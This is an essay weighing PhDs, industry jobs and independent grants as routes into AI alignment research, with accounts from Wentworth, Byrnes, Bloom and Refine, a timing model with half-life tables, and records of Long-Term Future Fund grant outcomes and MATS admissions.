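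The essayist told a reader that computing power is a medium-sized deal. Academics can often show that an idea works on a small model, of around seven billion parameters, but then have to hope that someone with a bigger budget will try it at scale. Interpretability, benchmarks, theory and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) need less computing power, and running a leading model or fine-tuning it a little is also fairly cheap. Ngo likewise considered interpretability much easier to do outside the companies than scalable oversight, the attempt to use powerful models to give better feedback during training. Still, the essayist regularly dropped ideas for lack of computing power, and lists of publications don't show those dropped ideas.

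Money can solve only part of the problem. For the cohort that begins in January 2027, MATS gives fellows on technical tracks up to $16,000 a month for computing, which pays for many experiments on publicly available models. The funding doesn't give them access to an unreleased model or to the meetings where people discuss what went wrong with it.

The access argument is a reason to take a job at a company, but only a weak reason to do a PhD. A doctoral student with an excellent supervisor may have no better access than an independent researcher with a decent grant. The argument also has little to do with being a beginner, since senior researchers outside the companies lack access to the same models. Someone choosing where to learn should probably give access less weight than mentoring, unless their question can be answered only by studying a company's own models.

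### Supervisors who teach the wrong things

Supervision can also do harm. One commenter on Gleave's post argued that many PhD programs teach bad methods of inference, reward obscure writing, encourage people to be possessive about ideas and sometimes give students reasons to commit fraud. The commenter thought almost any other job would be better preparation for research than a PhD without an adviser who does clear and honest work.

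The reply accepted much of this. Some labs do put publishing above everything else or ignore results that fail to replicate, and applicants should question current students before accepting an offer. But a PhD teaches a lot that doesn't depend on a brilliant adviser, such as comparing a method with a sensible baseline, repeating a run with different random seeds and reporting confidence intervals. According to the reply, these basics are remarkably often missing from the work of people in AI safety who had neither a PhD nor close mentoring. It added that most students with flawed advisers had turned out fine, though the admissions process might explain this.

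Whether a PhD improves research taste is less clear. In *What's the causal effect of a PhD?*, technicalities (2022) guessed that the chance is about 70% if the adviser has good taste and is available, but only 20% for PhDs in general. Rohin Shah, who knew Berkeley best, put the chance there at about 95% with or without such an adviser, if any improvement counts. He pointed out that students also learn from each other and from trying many projects. In reply, technicalities agreed about Berkeley, having had a much wider range of universities in mind, and suggested the harder test of whether a PhD improves taste more than four or more years of independent work alongside a full-time job. That comparison is much closer to the choice a beginner faces, but nobody in the discussion gave a probability for it.

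A PhD may involve little supervision. Hobbhahn, in the same discussion, said that his PhD had taught him to think about a problem when he couldn't ask anyone for help. He had come to believe that most of what a PhD teaches could be learned elsewhere with less suffering, and he usually advised people to apply for research jobs in industry. The essayist who left a German PhD describes long projects, perhaps one meeting a week, and supervisors who may not be experts in the student's topic. Another commenter on Gleave's post, who had a doctorate in cognitive psychology and neuroscience, estimated that developing and evaluating research programmes usually takes less than 1% of a PhD student's time.

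Research contributors tend to get plenty of feedback, but mostly on how they carry out an idea and seldom on whether they chose the right one. Gleave and colleagues say that companies often set their research agendas from the top and many alignment non-profits settle theirs in advance, so a contributor may get no practice exploring their own ideas. The non-profits' staff are also often fairly junior and may not be good mentors. Gleave still recommends that future leads spend a year or two as contributors, since companies often teach engineering faster and better than universities do. He advises them to check first whether they could publish and get a strong reference, and to keep their spending low in case they later live on a student's income.

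Several people thought he underrated these jobs. One commenter offered to bet that companies would train many more alignment researchers than academia, and guessed that five years as a research engineer is at least as good for research skills as most PhDs. Another, who had no undergraduate degree, had published papers without much mentoring before joining OpenAI. This person had spent substantial time there on their own research directions, with advice from a manager and many colleagues, but warned that the case was unusual. An applicant therefore can't tell much from the job title about how much independence a role offers, but could ask how many people on the team had chosen a project themselves within two years of joining as contributors.

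Gleave concedes that many PhD students have mental health problems and little support, but has the impression that independent researchers and the staff of some alignment non-profits may be just as badly off. He thinks a lot of the strain comes from open-ended research itself. More structured jobs often cause less strain, so someone prone to depression has a reason to prefer a well-managed team to either a PhD or a solo grant.

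### What the waiting costs

Five years of training is a long time if AI is changing quickly. A person's alignment work might stop being useful because AI systems have taken over the research, or because it is too late to affect how people build those systems. Nobody knows when that will happen, but a simple model shows how much the timing matters.

Suppose the period in which someone can do useful work has the same chance of ending every year, however long it has lasted (a constant hazard). Its half-life, h, is the number of years after which there is a 50% chance that it has ended. The expected useful time from today is h/ln 2, or about 1.44h. If someone delays by d years, the chance that the period hasn't ended by then is 2^(−d/h). If it hasn't, the expected time left is again 1.44h, because the hazard is constant. Someone who delays therefore has 2^(−d/h) times as much expected working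 time, and to break even, their later work has to be 2^(d/h) times as good as it would have been without the training.

A five-year delay leaves 71% of the working time if the half-life is ten years, and 18% if it is two years. The table shows how many times better the later work has to be to make up for the delay.

| Half-life of useful work | After a 12-week delay | After a one-year delay | After a five-year delay |
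|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 1.02 | 1.07 | 1.4 |
| 5 years | 1.03 | 1.15 | 2.0 |
| 2 years | 1.08 | 1.4 | 5.7 |

A short mentored programme is worthwhile even if the half-life is two years, because it only has to improve someone's work by 8% to make up for the delay. With a half-life of ten years, a PhD is worthwhile if it makes their work 50% better, but with a half-life of two years it would have to transform them. One person in the discussion of Gleave's post suggested that a PhD might plausibly make research three times as good, since a few projects produce most of the value. If that is right, a five-year PhD is worthwhile whenever the half-life is longer than about 3.2 years, but this result depends heavily on the threefold figure, which was only a suggestion.

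Gleave reasoned that if transformative AI is ten years away, five years of training leave five for research. A commenter objected that people confuse a 50% chance of transformative AI within ten years with its arrival in ten years. It could arrive next year, before the student can use the training, or in thirty years, when the student will have used the training for decades.

Lawsen (2023), then a career adviser at 80,000 Hours, did a similar calculation in *Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines*, using a forecast instead of a constant hazard. The forecasting site Metaculus gave a 41% chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive after January 2029, about six years ahead, and a 9% chance that it already existed. Assuming it didn't already exist, he put the chance of arrival after that date at 45% (41/91), so a six-year delay would be worthwhile if it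 slightly more than doubled a person's impact. That corresponds to a half-life of about 5.2 years. He didn't trust the forecast much and concluded that a person's fit for a particular PhD matters more than when AGI is expected. That conclusion is reasonable for half-lives of five or ten years but hard to defend at two, and anyone repeating the calculation today should use a current forecast.

Benjamin Todd replied that Lawsen had understated the urgency by treating every year before the transition as equally valuable. Early work can be worth more because later work builds on it, so 100 people working for one year won't achieve nearly as much as ten people working for ten years. For efforts to build up the AI safety community, he estimated that doing a year's work one year sooner makes it 10–20% more valuable. If research lost value at the same rate, the break-even figure for a five-year delay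 with a ten-year half-life would rise from 1.4 to between 2.3 and 3.5. Lawsen answered that some effects favor later work. People who work shortly before the transition will know much more about what the AI systems are like, and experienced leads may become more valuable as junior people join the field and need direction.

The model also assumes that people in training produce nothing useful, which is often false. Lawsen thought a PhD was more like a first research job than extra years of school, and mentioned Collin Burns, who had recently produced a notable alignment paper in the second year of his PhD. By 2026, MATS counted more than 150 papers co-authored by its participants. If a student does half as much useful work as they would have without the training, the break-even figure for five years of training falls from 5.7 to 3.3 with a two-year half-life, and from 1.4 to 1.2 with a ten-year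 one. If the student's topic has nothing to do with safety, the original figures are about right.

Most beginners who skip training to work alone won't do useful work from the first day, contrary to a second assumption. If they would take two years to become useful, a five-year PhD delays their useful work by only three years. To make up for that delay, the later work has to be 2.8 times as good if the value of work halves every two years, or 1.2 times as good if it halves every ten.

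Students can also leave early. Lawsen observed that dropping out of a PhD is easier than getting into one, so a student who comes to expect advanced AI sooner can switch to direct work, provided they change their mind before it arrives. The essayist in Germany had promised at the start to reconsider the PhD later, and left at that point.

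## First-hand accounts from people who worked alone

Both sides of the debate rely on guesses about what happens when a beginner works without a supervisor. Some people who tried it have described how it went in grant reports, interviews and comments on other people's advice. People cite Wentworth, Byrnes, Neel Nanda and Joseph Bloom as successes. All four had better preparation than most beginners, and only Wentworth has stayed independent.

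### Wentworth's year without a grant

Wentworth quit his job as a data scientist in late 2018. He had already written a fair amount on LessWrong, a forum where alignment researchers publish much of their informal work, and had studied some problems about agency. He tried a few things over the next year before settling on alignment. In November 2019, the Long-Term Future Fund (2019) listed a $30,000 grant for him to build a theory of abstraction, using real-world systems to get quick feedback. In 2021, aged 29, he expected to make about $90,000 for the year. Each grant application took him about a day.

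He therefore went about a year without a grant, which someone with rent to pay and no savings couldn't have done. He guesses that someone who knew what he knew in 2018 would need only a few months if they knew from the start that they wanted to work on alignment. But he already knew a lot by then. He never went to graduate school, though he says his undergraduate courses looked much like a doctoral programme.

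Wentworth's project also gave him a way to check ideas without asking anyone. He studies natural abstractions, and *The Plan* (2025) gives the example of a gas in a box. Every collision between two molecules amplifies any uncertainty about how they are moving. Any observer, whether a human, an alien or a superintelligent machine, therefore soon loses all the information that could help predict the gas, except for its energy, its volume and the number of molecules. A good theory of abstraction should pick out the same quantities, so Wentworth can check whether his does, then try it on other ordinary systems. A successful check on the gas would show that the theory describes gases correctly, but not that it will help anyone align an AI.

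Wentworth's main result so far is the idea of a natural latent. He spent most of 2023 and 2024 on it, more than three years after his first grant. Roughly, a natural latent is information that someone could recover from many different parts of a system and that accounts for how those parts are related. The energy of a gas is an example. Wentworth writes that one could reasonably call natural latents the only rigorous foothold on the core problem so far. A reader replied that natural latents didn't look like much progress, especially given how close Wentworth had said he was, and that he had jumped from a few examples to a general theory. The reader admitted they hadn't followed the work in detail since summer 2024.

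No employer or examiner will settle this disagreement. At the end of 2025, six years after his first grant, Wentworth was still pursuing his own agenda and had at least one collaborator. Hobbhahn writes in *Some advice on independent research* that Wentworth had also supervised many fellows in one MATS cohort, with great outcomes. Wentworth's career is clearly a success in that he has kept going and other people want to learn from him, but the quality of his research is much harder to judge.

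### Byrnes's hobby

Byrnes took less financial risk and had stronger credentials. In *The Man Who Might SOLVE AI Alignment*, Shapira introduces him as a physicist with a Berkeley doctorate and a Harvard postdoc. Around March 2019, Byrnes had just finished with his third intense internet hobby and chose alignment as the next one. He had children and a full-time job in industry.

He began with a talk that summarised the field for newcomers. He gave it to one audience and failed to arrange a second. The talk was useful mainly because he finds it easier to study a subject when he has a use for the knowledge. Then he blogged about some original ideas, but they turned out to be bad. He wrote about different ones in his free time for about a year.

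Around June 2020 Byrnes started looking for money to do this full-time. The LTFF rejected him but told him what was missing from his application. He had little spare time, so he followed the advice bit by bit. Meanwhile, people passed the rejected application around, and another funder offered him a grant a few months later. He went full-time in about 2021, and the Astera Institute, a foundation in California, hired him the following year to continue his reading and research. His work is mostly about what would happen if future AI worked like the human brain. He is still a research fellow there and was still publishing in August 2026. Because he has an employer, he is now independent only in the broad sense.

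He took about two years to go from a hobby to a grant, and he had a salary throughout. He worked on his first ideas, which were bad, in the evenings and on weekends. If he had quit his job in March 2019 on a six-month grant, he might have had only those ideas to show the funder at the end. He calls starting research while keeping a job the extremely low-risk option, though he adds that it is exhausting alongside a job and children and that some jobs leave no energy for it.

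Public writing seems to have helped both men get noticed. One forum commenter, who knew the field mostly from online discussion, listed Wentworth and Byrnes among the people they would be most excited to fund, because of the two men's posts and comments. Other applicants had someone to vouch for them. In the round that paid Wentworth, the Long-Term Future Fund gave Vojtěch Kovařík $43,000 to spend a year moving into AI safety. According to the fund's *November 2019 short grant writeups*, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford had told its managers that Kovařík did well there. Someone who has never worked with anyone in the field has to write enough for strangers to form an opinion of them, which took Byrnes at least a year.

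### Nanda and Bloom

Nanda is a poor example of starting alone, though Hobbhahn described him as being on a similar path to Wentworth. Nanda worked on Anthropic's interpretability team under Chris Olah before he did independent research, and he now runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind. If anything, his career supports the advice to learn from experienced people first.

Bloom had less research experience than Byrnes or Nanda. He had a double degree in computational biology and statistics and had worked in a protein engineering lab, which lost its funding. He took a one-year technical business degree, then spent two years at a start-up that studied proteins, where he wrote software and published a paper benchmarking its product. In *Joseph Bloom on choosing AI alignment over bio*, a 2023 interview with his brother, he said that he read a very pessimistic essay about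 AI by Eliezer Yudkowsky in mid-2022 and quit his job a few months later.

Bloom had money when he quit. In his introduction on a forum, he mentions a regrant from FTX, meaning that someone with a budget from the FTX donors had chosen to fund him. He spent two or three months deciding between AI and pandemic prevention, taking courses in both and questioning experts. By July 2023 he had worked independently for about six months, and he then received $25,000 for another six, as Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* records. Manifund is a funding platform that also gives individuals budgets to make grants.

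Bloom apparently also wrote a 2023 forum comment arguing that employers want people with experience of working independently. The commenter had quit a job the previous year, upskilled for six months and helped with TransformerLens, an open-source interpretability package, all of which fits Bloom. The commenter recommended choosing work in which you soon find out whether something works, and asking good engineers for help, since they are easier to find than research mentors. To make up for the lack of colleagues, the commenter also imagined what an engineer, a scientist, a manager and an outsider would say about each decision, and wrote up these imaginary meetings.

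Bloom set out to learn how a small model represents its goals, using models trained on records of past behaviour to move around a simple grid. For the first three months of the Manifund grant, he worked with Jay Bailey. After several negative results, they found the model's internal representation of the grid and changed it. Next he worked with Matthew Watkins on how language models can spell words when they receive text in chunks rather than as separate letters. They found information about letters inside a model and could edit it, but the edits had odd effects. When they removed a letter, the model tended to predict later letters from the same word.

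In an unusually frank progress report on Manifund, Bloom wrote that the work had gone more slowly than he expected, that neither of the two posts about it had been popular on LessWrong, and that he didn't feel he could claim to have advanced alignment or interpretability much. He had bet that interpreting language models directly would be harder than it turned out to be. Some researchers liked the results but thought the slow progress was a reason to change direction.

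He took the advice, and his two main funders and Nanda agreed to let him switch to sparse autoencoders, a technique that splits a model's internal activity into many separate concepts, many of which people can recognise. He built his own software for training them and continued under Nanda's supervision at MATS. He already had another grant for six more months and didn't take MATS's money. He worried about the cost of computing. Training one autoencoder on a small model cost about $36 (12 hours at $3 an hour), but he expected to need many of them and thought his old budget of $10,000 a year might be two to five times too low.

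Joseph Bloom's software, SAE Lens, came about a year and a half after he quit his job and became widely used. He later co-founded Decode Research, a non-profit that builds interpretability tools, and MATS's *Joseph Bloom* lists him as Head of Model Transparency at the UK AI Security Institute. Bloom still describes his early work on grids as independent research, which is accurate, but he did the work he became known for after finding a mentor.

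### Projects that shrink and people who lose heart

Bloom changed direction while he still had grant money. Otherwise, his grant might have ended like the typical one Hobbhahn describes, with an unfinished piece of a project that kept shrinking. Hobbhahn thinks many people don't know they can change direction like this, or find it frightening. An independent researcher has to write to strangers, set deadlines and show people unfinished ideas without anyone asking them to. Bloom had the advantage of already knowing people who could tell him that the project wasn't working, because he had helped Nanda with TransformerLens and Callum McDougall with ARENA, a training course for alignment engineers.

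Hobbhahn also recommends planning from the start to publish an answer to the research question, even if the answer is that nothing worked. This makes the end of a grant less disappointing, but it can't save a project that was too big.

A software developer who set out to become a research engineer in 2022 has written about this kind of mistake. The developer had several years of senior experience and planned to spend about six months on the change. Russia invaded Ukraine that February, and in the summer the developer emigrated while still trying to study. Reading research papers in English was slow, and the developer spent too much time on theory for someone better suited to engineering. In 2023 the developer put 453 hours, or nine to ten hours a week over ten to twelve months, into one project that began at AI Safety Camp, a part-time programme for research teams. The team eventually got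 a paper into a workshop at a major machine learning conference, but the developer thinks they should have published what they had when the camp ended, since the extra months didn't improve the results.

A much smaller project went better. The developer spent a few hours on each of two proposals for a UK AI Security Institute bounty, then about three weeks building one of them, and won. This helped the developer more than either MATS or ARENA, which took far longer. The developer still advises beginners to join a structured programme, then start with projects of one or two months that senior researchers have approved. The long project was a team effort, so its failure is weak evidence about working alone, though it suggests that beginners can also waste months on the wrong project in a team.

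The beginner who lost heart after trying to do something entirely original had instead expected too much too soon. They did get feedback and learn from their mistakes, and then started thinking about what makes alignment hard. They later decided it is better to start out expecting to spend a while building skills. The same first project might have felt like a reasonable start to someone with that expectation.

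People can also regret having waited. In *I got into AI at the worst time possible*, a former cybersecurity worker recalls believing that they had plenty of time and first needed to establish themselves and earn enough money. In autumn 2022 they quit, with an LTFF grant for a year of upskilling, and were content to be doing work they thought mattered. ChatGPT came out two months later. Someone who plans a year of study may find that the field has changed before they finish, and if they study alone, they have no colleagues to tell them which parts of the plan to drop.

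Having a mentor doesn't guarantee progress either. In *Reflections on my first year of AI safety research*, a newcomer describes getting little done at MATS. They didn't settle on a project early and didn't want to push things forward on their own. They also spent time on their weak mathematics instead of using their strength in engineering. They had applied to whichever mentors they could, so they weren't very excited about the work. They became interested in interpretability during the programme and decided to pursue it after they went home. A seventh-year doctoral student, whose thesis was highly unlikely to be of any use for alignment, warned readers of Wentworth's advice not to end up in the same position.

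Full accounts of burnout are harder to find. One commenter thought that a serious alignment hobby takes about as much commitment as a career change and has led to enough burnout that people should plan for it. The commenter did not object to people trying the work for a month to see if it feels good, and worried mainly about those who push themselves to continue out of obligation. This account is second-hand, but it fits Byrnes's description of how tiring his hobby was, even though he enjoyed it.

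### Refine

Adam Shimi tried to produce more people like Wentworth and Byrnes. In 2022 he ran Refine, a three-month, fully paid fellowship in London for aspiring independent researchers, hosted by the AI company Conjecture. The fellows were supposed to find new directions in conceptual alignment research and get funding for them. Shimi had noticed how little feedback newcomers receive. He explained in Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* that even established researchers get few comments on the Alignment Forum, where much of this research appears. The main alternative is to ask other researchers, and a newcomer usually doesn't know any.

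Shimi wanted Refine's five participants to leave with research agendas radically different from existing ones. By that standard, he scored the result zero out of five in Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine*. Two were pursuing their own ideas, but these weren't radically different from established approaches. One was still working out an agenda, another had found a neglected way to help the field grow, and the fifth felt they needed more training before working on alignment directly.

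He blamed himself for much of this. He had advertised in the usual online communities, so he got similar applicants and had no chance of finding a linguist or a sociologist. He thinks such a programme should select people who want to start on alignment at once, can put up with the emotional and financial strain, have their own ideas and can change their minds after a mistake. Each participant was weak in at least one of these. He also wished he had spent the first weeks finding holes in their understanding of the problem. One commenter pointed out that, unlike MATS, Refine didn't match each participant with a mentor, although Shimi did give them feedback.

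Despite the score, all the participants said they would highly recommend Refine and that it had been more useful than what they would otherwise have done. Together they published about 25 posts on the Alignment Forum. Several established researchers told Shimi that the participants had a deep understanding of alignment by the end, though some of the participants had been working in the field before they came.

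Zero out of five is also weak evidence about how often people can do this. If each participant had a 45% chance of success, all five would still fail about 5% of the time (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). Three months is a very short time, too. Wentworth took about a year to settle on alignment, and Byrnes's first ideas were bad. Shimi would probably have counted both as failures if he had assessed them three months after they started.

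Refine is still discouraging for anyone who expects money and free time to be enough. Its participants had both, as well as each other's company and regular feedback from someone who knew the field. Shimi didn't plan another cohort. He had come to doubt Refine's goal, because training people to find new directions leaves the next generation to answer the hard question of what to do about alignment.

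### Someone who chose an organisation

One person who had considered independent research in AI strategy and governance joined the events team at the Centre for Effective Altruism, a non-profit that organises conferences. About a year later, they were roughly 60% sure that this had been the right choice. Experienced colleagues regularly commented on their ideas, emails and documents, and the person learned many small things that would have taken more effort alone, such as how to write a document that busy people can skim. When they became very anxious about a project, they told their manager, and the two reviewed the state of each part. By the end of the week, the person felt much better. The employer's private healthcare also helped with the effects of a concussion.

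They weren't against independent projects, and said some early ones had helped them get this job. But they thought most of the benefit of such projects comes later, when a person is no longer independent, because big changes usually take a group working in the same direction for a long time. One reader, who had joined a different large organisation and agreed with much of this, worried about becoming too comfortable to leave and start something new.

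This comparison is limited because the job was organising events and the alternative was research on policy and strategy. A research team might have offered less support but more useful practice. Still, a lone researcher who panics about a failing project has to find someone willing to go through it with them, and may not think to ask.

### What the people who did well had

The table compares the cases where people have described their starting point. It leaves out Nanda because he learned on a team first.

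| Case | Skills at the start | Income at the start | Sources of feedback | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wentworth | Broad technical degree, data science job | No grant for about a year | Forum discussion, tests on physical systems | One year to a grant, over three more to his main result |
| Byrnes | Physics doctorate and postdoc | Salary from another job | Forum discussion, a funder's comments | About two years to a grant |
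| Bloom | Lab work, start-up job, one published paper | Grant for upskilling | Collaborators, other researchers, later Nanda | About a year and a half to widely used software |
| Software developer | Several years of senior engineering | Some support and a stipend, but no stable income | Project team, training programmes | Nearly two years to a workshop paper |
| Refine participants | Mixed, some already in alignment | Full pay for three months | Shimi and each other | No radically new agenda in three months |

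Prior skill helped, but it had to be the right kind. The software developer could write good code but struggled to choose a project of a sensible size. Bloom had already been responsible for whole projects at his start-up, both building things and explaining why they were worth building. He thinks many newcomers do only theory or only experiments, and get stuck until someone else supplies the other half. Someone who has done several kinds of work at a small company may therefore be better prepared than their lack of research papers suggests.

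None of the three successful people had to produce good research within a few months to pay the rent. Wentworth could manage a year without a grant, Byrnes had a salary and Bloom had a grant meant for learning. One reader of Wentworth's advice said they had once longed for the lifestyle of an independent researcher, and warned that people who feel that way may not have enough of a safety net. Savings don't solve every problem. In France, where Shimi has done independent research, being self-employed makes it harder to rent a flat or get a loan, so he had a non-profit administer his grants and employ him.

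Feedback was slow in every case, but the people who did well found some way to speed it up. Wentworth tested his mathematics on systems that physicists already understand. Bloom ran experiments on small models. Byrnes mostly had to wait for comments, which may be one reason he took a while to discard his bad ideas. Fast results don't help much, though, if the researcher can't interpret them. One experienced commenter gave an example from reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it. A beginner might spend weeks adjusting the rewards without knowing that the program caps them. A colleague might see this in minutes, but the beginner may conclude that the idea was bad.

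Informal mentors are the hardest factor to judge. Bloom got to know Nanda by working on Nanda's software, then asked him for advice, and later worked under him. An unknown person can begin the same way without an invitation, by helping a busy researcher with an open-source project before asking for anything. Wentworth and Byrnes seem to have relied more on public discussion with many people. Byrnes got a second chance at funding because strangers thought his rejected application was worth passing on.

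These advantages tend to go together. People with a good technical education also find it easier to get a well-paid job, save money and get replies from researchers. There are too few cases to separate the effect of any one advantage from the others, or from luck.

### Why published accounts overstate success

People who do well have more reasons to publish their story, and podcasters and newcomers looking for advice have more reasons to ask for it. Someone who spent a year on a failed project and went back to their old job may prefer not to write about it, and probably has fewer readers if they do.

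Published accounts overstate the success rate if people who succeed are more likely to write about their experience. The odds of success among these accounts equal the true odds multiplied by how many times as likely successful people are to publish. Suppose that 10% of people who start alone succeed, and that they are ten times as likely as the others to publish. The true odds of one to nine become ten to nine among published accounts, so about 53% of the accounts describe success. If successful people are thirty times as likely to publish, the share is about 77%. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones, so a beginner can't estimate their chances by counting published accounts.

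Funders select successes too. In 2026, Manifund presented its best early grants while raising money for new ones. Its staff asked an AI model to rank past grants in hindsight and featured six of the top eight. They argued that a few successes can prove the value of the programme. By their estimate, one grant of $143,000 to the research group Timaeus was worth more than the $5.2 million they had given away in total. That argument is reasonable for a funder, which can do very well even if most of its grants fail. But a beginner has only one career, so the typical result matters much more to them than the best one.

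Even accurate success stories tend to lose their awkward details over time. Manifund's later summary of Bloom's grant goes from the $25,000 to SAE Lens, a partnership with DeepMind and his government job. It leaves out the months of work on grids and spelling, the advice to change direction and the mentor at MATS. Bloom described all of these in a report he wrote on Manifund during the grant, before he knew how things would turn out. A beginner who reads only the summary could easily conclude that he had the right idea from the start and carried it out alone.

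Shimi's report on Refine avoids part of this problem because it covers every participant, including the one who felt unready. He chose the participants and the standard, but he couldn't leave anyone out without readers noticing. Grant reports are useful for a similar reason, provided that people write them before they know how the work will turn out.

Selected stories can still disprove a general claim. Byrnes's story shows that someone can enter the field without moving city, quitting a job or joining a programme, and that a rejection from the main funder doesn't have to end the attempt. The stories also show how people got from one stage to the next, which a success rate would not.

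These accounts are biased towards success, so if people with little training often did well alone, newcomers would constantly hear about them. But the four well-known people whom advisers cite as examples had a physics doctorate, time on a leading interpretability team, a technical education close to graduate level, or a mixture of lab and start-up experience. Their careers give an untrained beginner very little reason to expect the same result, though they can't prove that such beginners never succeed alone.

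## Outcome records of grants and mentored programmes

Funders and programmes have lists of everyone they supported, including people who never wrote about how it went. Those lists can correct some of the bias in published success stories if someone checks what each person did with the money.

### The LTFF's early grantees

Sempere (2021), in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, did this for two early LTFF rounds (November 2018 and April 2019). The April round was much larger, at $875,150 for 21 grantees, according to the Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019). Grantees had at least two years to produce something before Sempere looked.

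He searched briefly for each grantee on Google, LessWrong and the EA Forum, a discussion site about effective altruism. He contacted few people because he wanted most of the value of a full evaluation in a fraction of the time. He left out five grants worth $195,000 because of a perceived conflict of interest and sorted the other 23 into five categories.

| Outcome | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
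| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

Eleven of the 23 grants (48%) did at least as well as expected, and they received 41% of the money. Sempere spoke of a success rate of 30 to 40%. Part of him found that rate disappointing, but he thought it might mean the fund was taking about the right amount of risk.

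Sempere could find little about six of the grants, which makes any success rate uncertain. If all six went well, the success rate rises from 48% to 74%. These six averaged about $48,000, compared with $30,000 for the others. At first Sempere assumed that a grantee with no visible results had produced none, but when he followed up on some of these grants, he found work that was unpublished or hard to find. This problem probably affects independent researchers more than most, since they have no employer to list their work on a website. In 2019, one forum commenter noticed that most people with individual AI safety research grants had little or no online presence.

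Sempere gave no separate figure for independent researchers, and readers can't calculate one from what he published. The 23 grants funded many kinds of project. Robert Miles received $39,000 to make videos about alignment, which Sempere rated more successful than expected, and a community centre in Moscow received $50,000. He published only those two evaluations. He worried that a public list of failures would hurt people who had taken a sensible risk, and that some of his judgements might be wrong.

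His most useful observation for a beginner is that grantees who had already done the kind of work they proposed seemed to do significantly better. He suggested a model in which people first show they can do the work by doing it for free, and get paid later. Byrnes followed roughly this path, but people without savings or spare time cannot.

### The LTFF's later grants

The fund soon grew much larger. It spent $1.4 million in 2020, and the Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021) projected $3–8 million for that year. Between January 2022 and April 2023, the fund paid out $12.16 million in 327 grants, averaging about $37,000. Those 16 months account for roughly 40% of all the grants it has made, so Sempere's sample comes from a period quite unlike the fund's busiest one.

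The Long-Term Future Fund's report on those months did not sort the grants by type, and many would be hard to sort. One person, for example, received $43,600 for seven months of independent interpretability research combined with studying machine learning engineering. Small grants for study were common. Of the 15 grants listed for July 2022, seven paid for courses, self-study or practice projects, and together they made up about $25,000 of the month's $417,000. The fund sometimes paid far more for study, as in June 2022, when it approved $110,000 for one person to spend a year upskilling.

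Grants of the same length also varied widely in size. In June and July 2022, four people received six-month grants of $4,524, $15,000, $47,074 and $70,000 to study or research alignment. The amounts differed partly because managers often offered a new grantee about 70% of what they thought the person could earn in industry. Oliver Habryka, one of the managers, wanted stipends high enough that talented people wouldn't all take industry jobs, but low enough to put off anyone who saw a grant as a way to be paid without much supervision or visible progress.

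A reader of the report asked what fraction of people with upskilling grants were doing useful work several years later. A fund manager replied that nothing was public yet, but that some light internal checks suggested the grants often got people into valuable work fairly quickly. The fund was planning a proper evaluation, preferably with outsiders. Until then, the main evidence that the grants worked was the impression of the people who had chosen them. A grantmaker at another organisation was keen to see the data because it would affect how often they recommended independent research.

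Outsiders have been more critical. One searched for the results of LTFF grants and complained of independent researchers whose proposals hadn't led to any published papers. Someone from the fund replied by asking for the list of grants, to compare it with the grantees' progress reports. The critic may have been right about many of them, but Sempere's experience shows that a search can easily miss existing work.

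Renewals give another rough measure of success. In 2019 a manager said the team had little time for follow-up but expected many grantees to reapply, and would then look closely at their work. Alex Turner, for example, received three grants between 2020 and 2022 before the fund approved $220,000 for another year of research. Habryka wasn't excited about Turner's research directions, but he considered these grants among the fund's best in recent years because Turner had found more of interest in those directions than Habryka had expected. People who never reapply may have failed, found a job or decided to do something else, so renewals provide little information about them.

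The managers also found it hard to judge finished research. In its 2024 payout report, the Long-Term Future Fund described a dispute about sparse autoencoders, the technique that Bloom moved on to. Independent researchers and Anthropic had published work on them at around the same time. After reading a draft, a senior figure in technical AI safety objected strongly to how a manager had described the two, arguing that Anthropic's work was much more valuable because, unlike the independent work, it gave other researchers enough evidence to build on. The manager found this plausible but not overwhelmingly convincing, and admitted to lacking the technical knowledge to decide. A theory of agency would probably be even harder to judge than this work, which was experimental and on a popular subject.

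At least one manager considered independent research a second choice. When Thomas Larsen evaluated Bloom's application for $50,000, he encouraged Bloom to apply to AI safety organisations as well, because he thought working at one was generally more productive. Those jobs were competitive, and Larsen thought it would be great to pay Bloom to work alone if no organisation hired him.

### Less money and higher standards

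People who live on grants depend on how much money a funder has that year, however good their work is. Applications to the LTFF rose from about 35 a month in late 2021 to 90 a month in early 2023. Money became scarcer at the end of 2022, after the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founders had been major donors. The LTFF's managers then raised their standards, and by their own ratings, 28% of the grants they had made earlier in 2022 would not have met the new ones.

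By July 2023 the fund had less than $1 million in reserve and had recently been spending about that much each month. Its managers put on hold roughly the weakest 40% of the grants that met the new standard. One person who had applied in April wrote that they had emailed twice in four months and heard nothing, and a manager apologised. Someone with a salary can put up with a delay like this, but it could end the career of an independent researcher waiting for a renewal.

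With the LTFF closing, some of the funding for people with their own agendas now comes through employment. MATS runs a residency of 6 to 24 months for researchers who want to pursue a long-term agenda largely independently. According to *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (Larkin, 2026), it pays $155,000 to $285,000 a year and takes up to 30 people annually. Residents have advisers from AI companies and government institutes, and spend at least a third of their time in a MATS office. MATS says it judges applicants by the quality and seriousness of their work, whatever their job titles, so a beginner with no work to show would struggle to get in. In 2022 the same beginner might have received a small grant from the LTFF.

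### Getting into a mentored programme

Admission figures help in interpreting outcome figures, because a programme that accepts one applicant in 20 will have impressive alumni even if it teaches them nothing. For summer 2026, MATS made offers to about 5.5% of its applicants. A language model removed those who clearly fell short, and models then graded the rest against written criteria. About 600 reached the final stage, where they applied to particular mentors, and a fifth of them received offers.

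On the experimental research track, half of an applicant's score came from research skills, 35% from technical execution and 15% from soft skills. MATS also multiplied the research score by 1 for experience directly relevant to the applicant's chosen mentors, 0.85 for experience in a neighbouring area and 0.6 for distant experience. An otherwise perfect applicant from a distant field could therefore score at most 80 out of 100. This is sensible if the aim is to find people who can be useful to a mentor within weeks. But it also means most people who get in already have a good start on a research career, and it works against the outsiders with unusual knowledge whom Wentworth wanted to attract.

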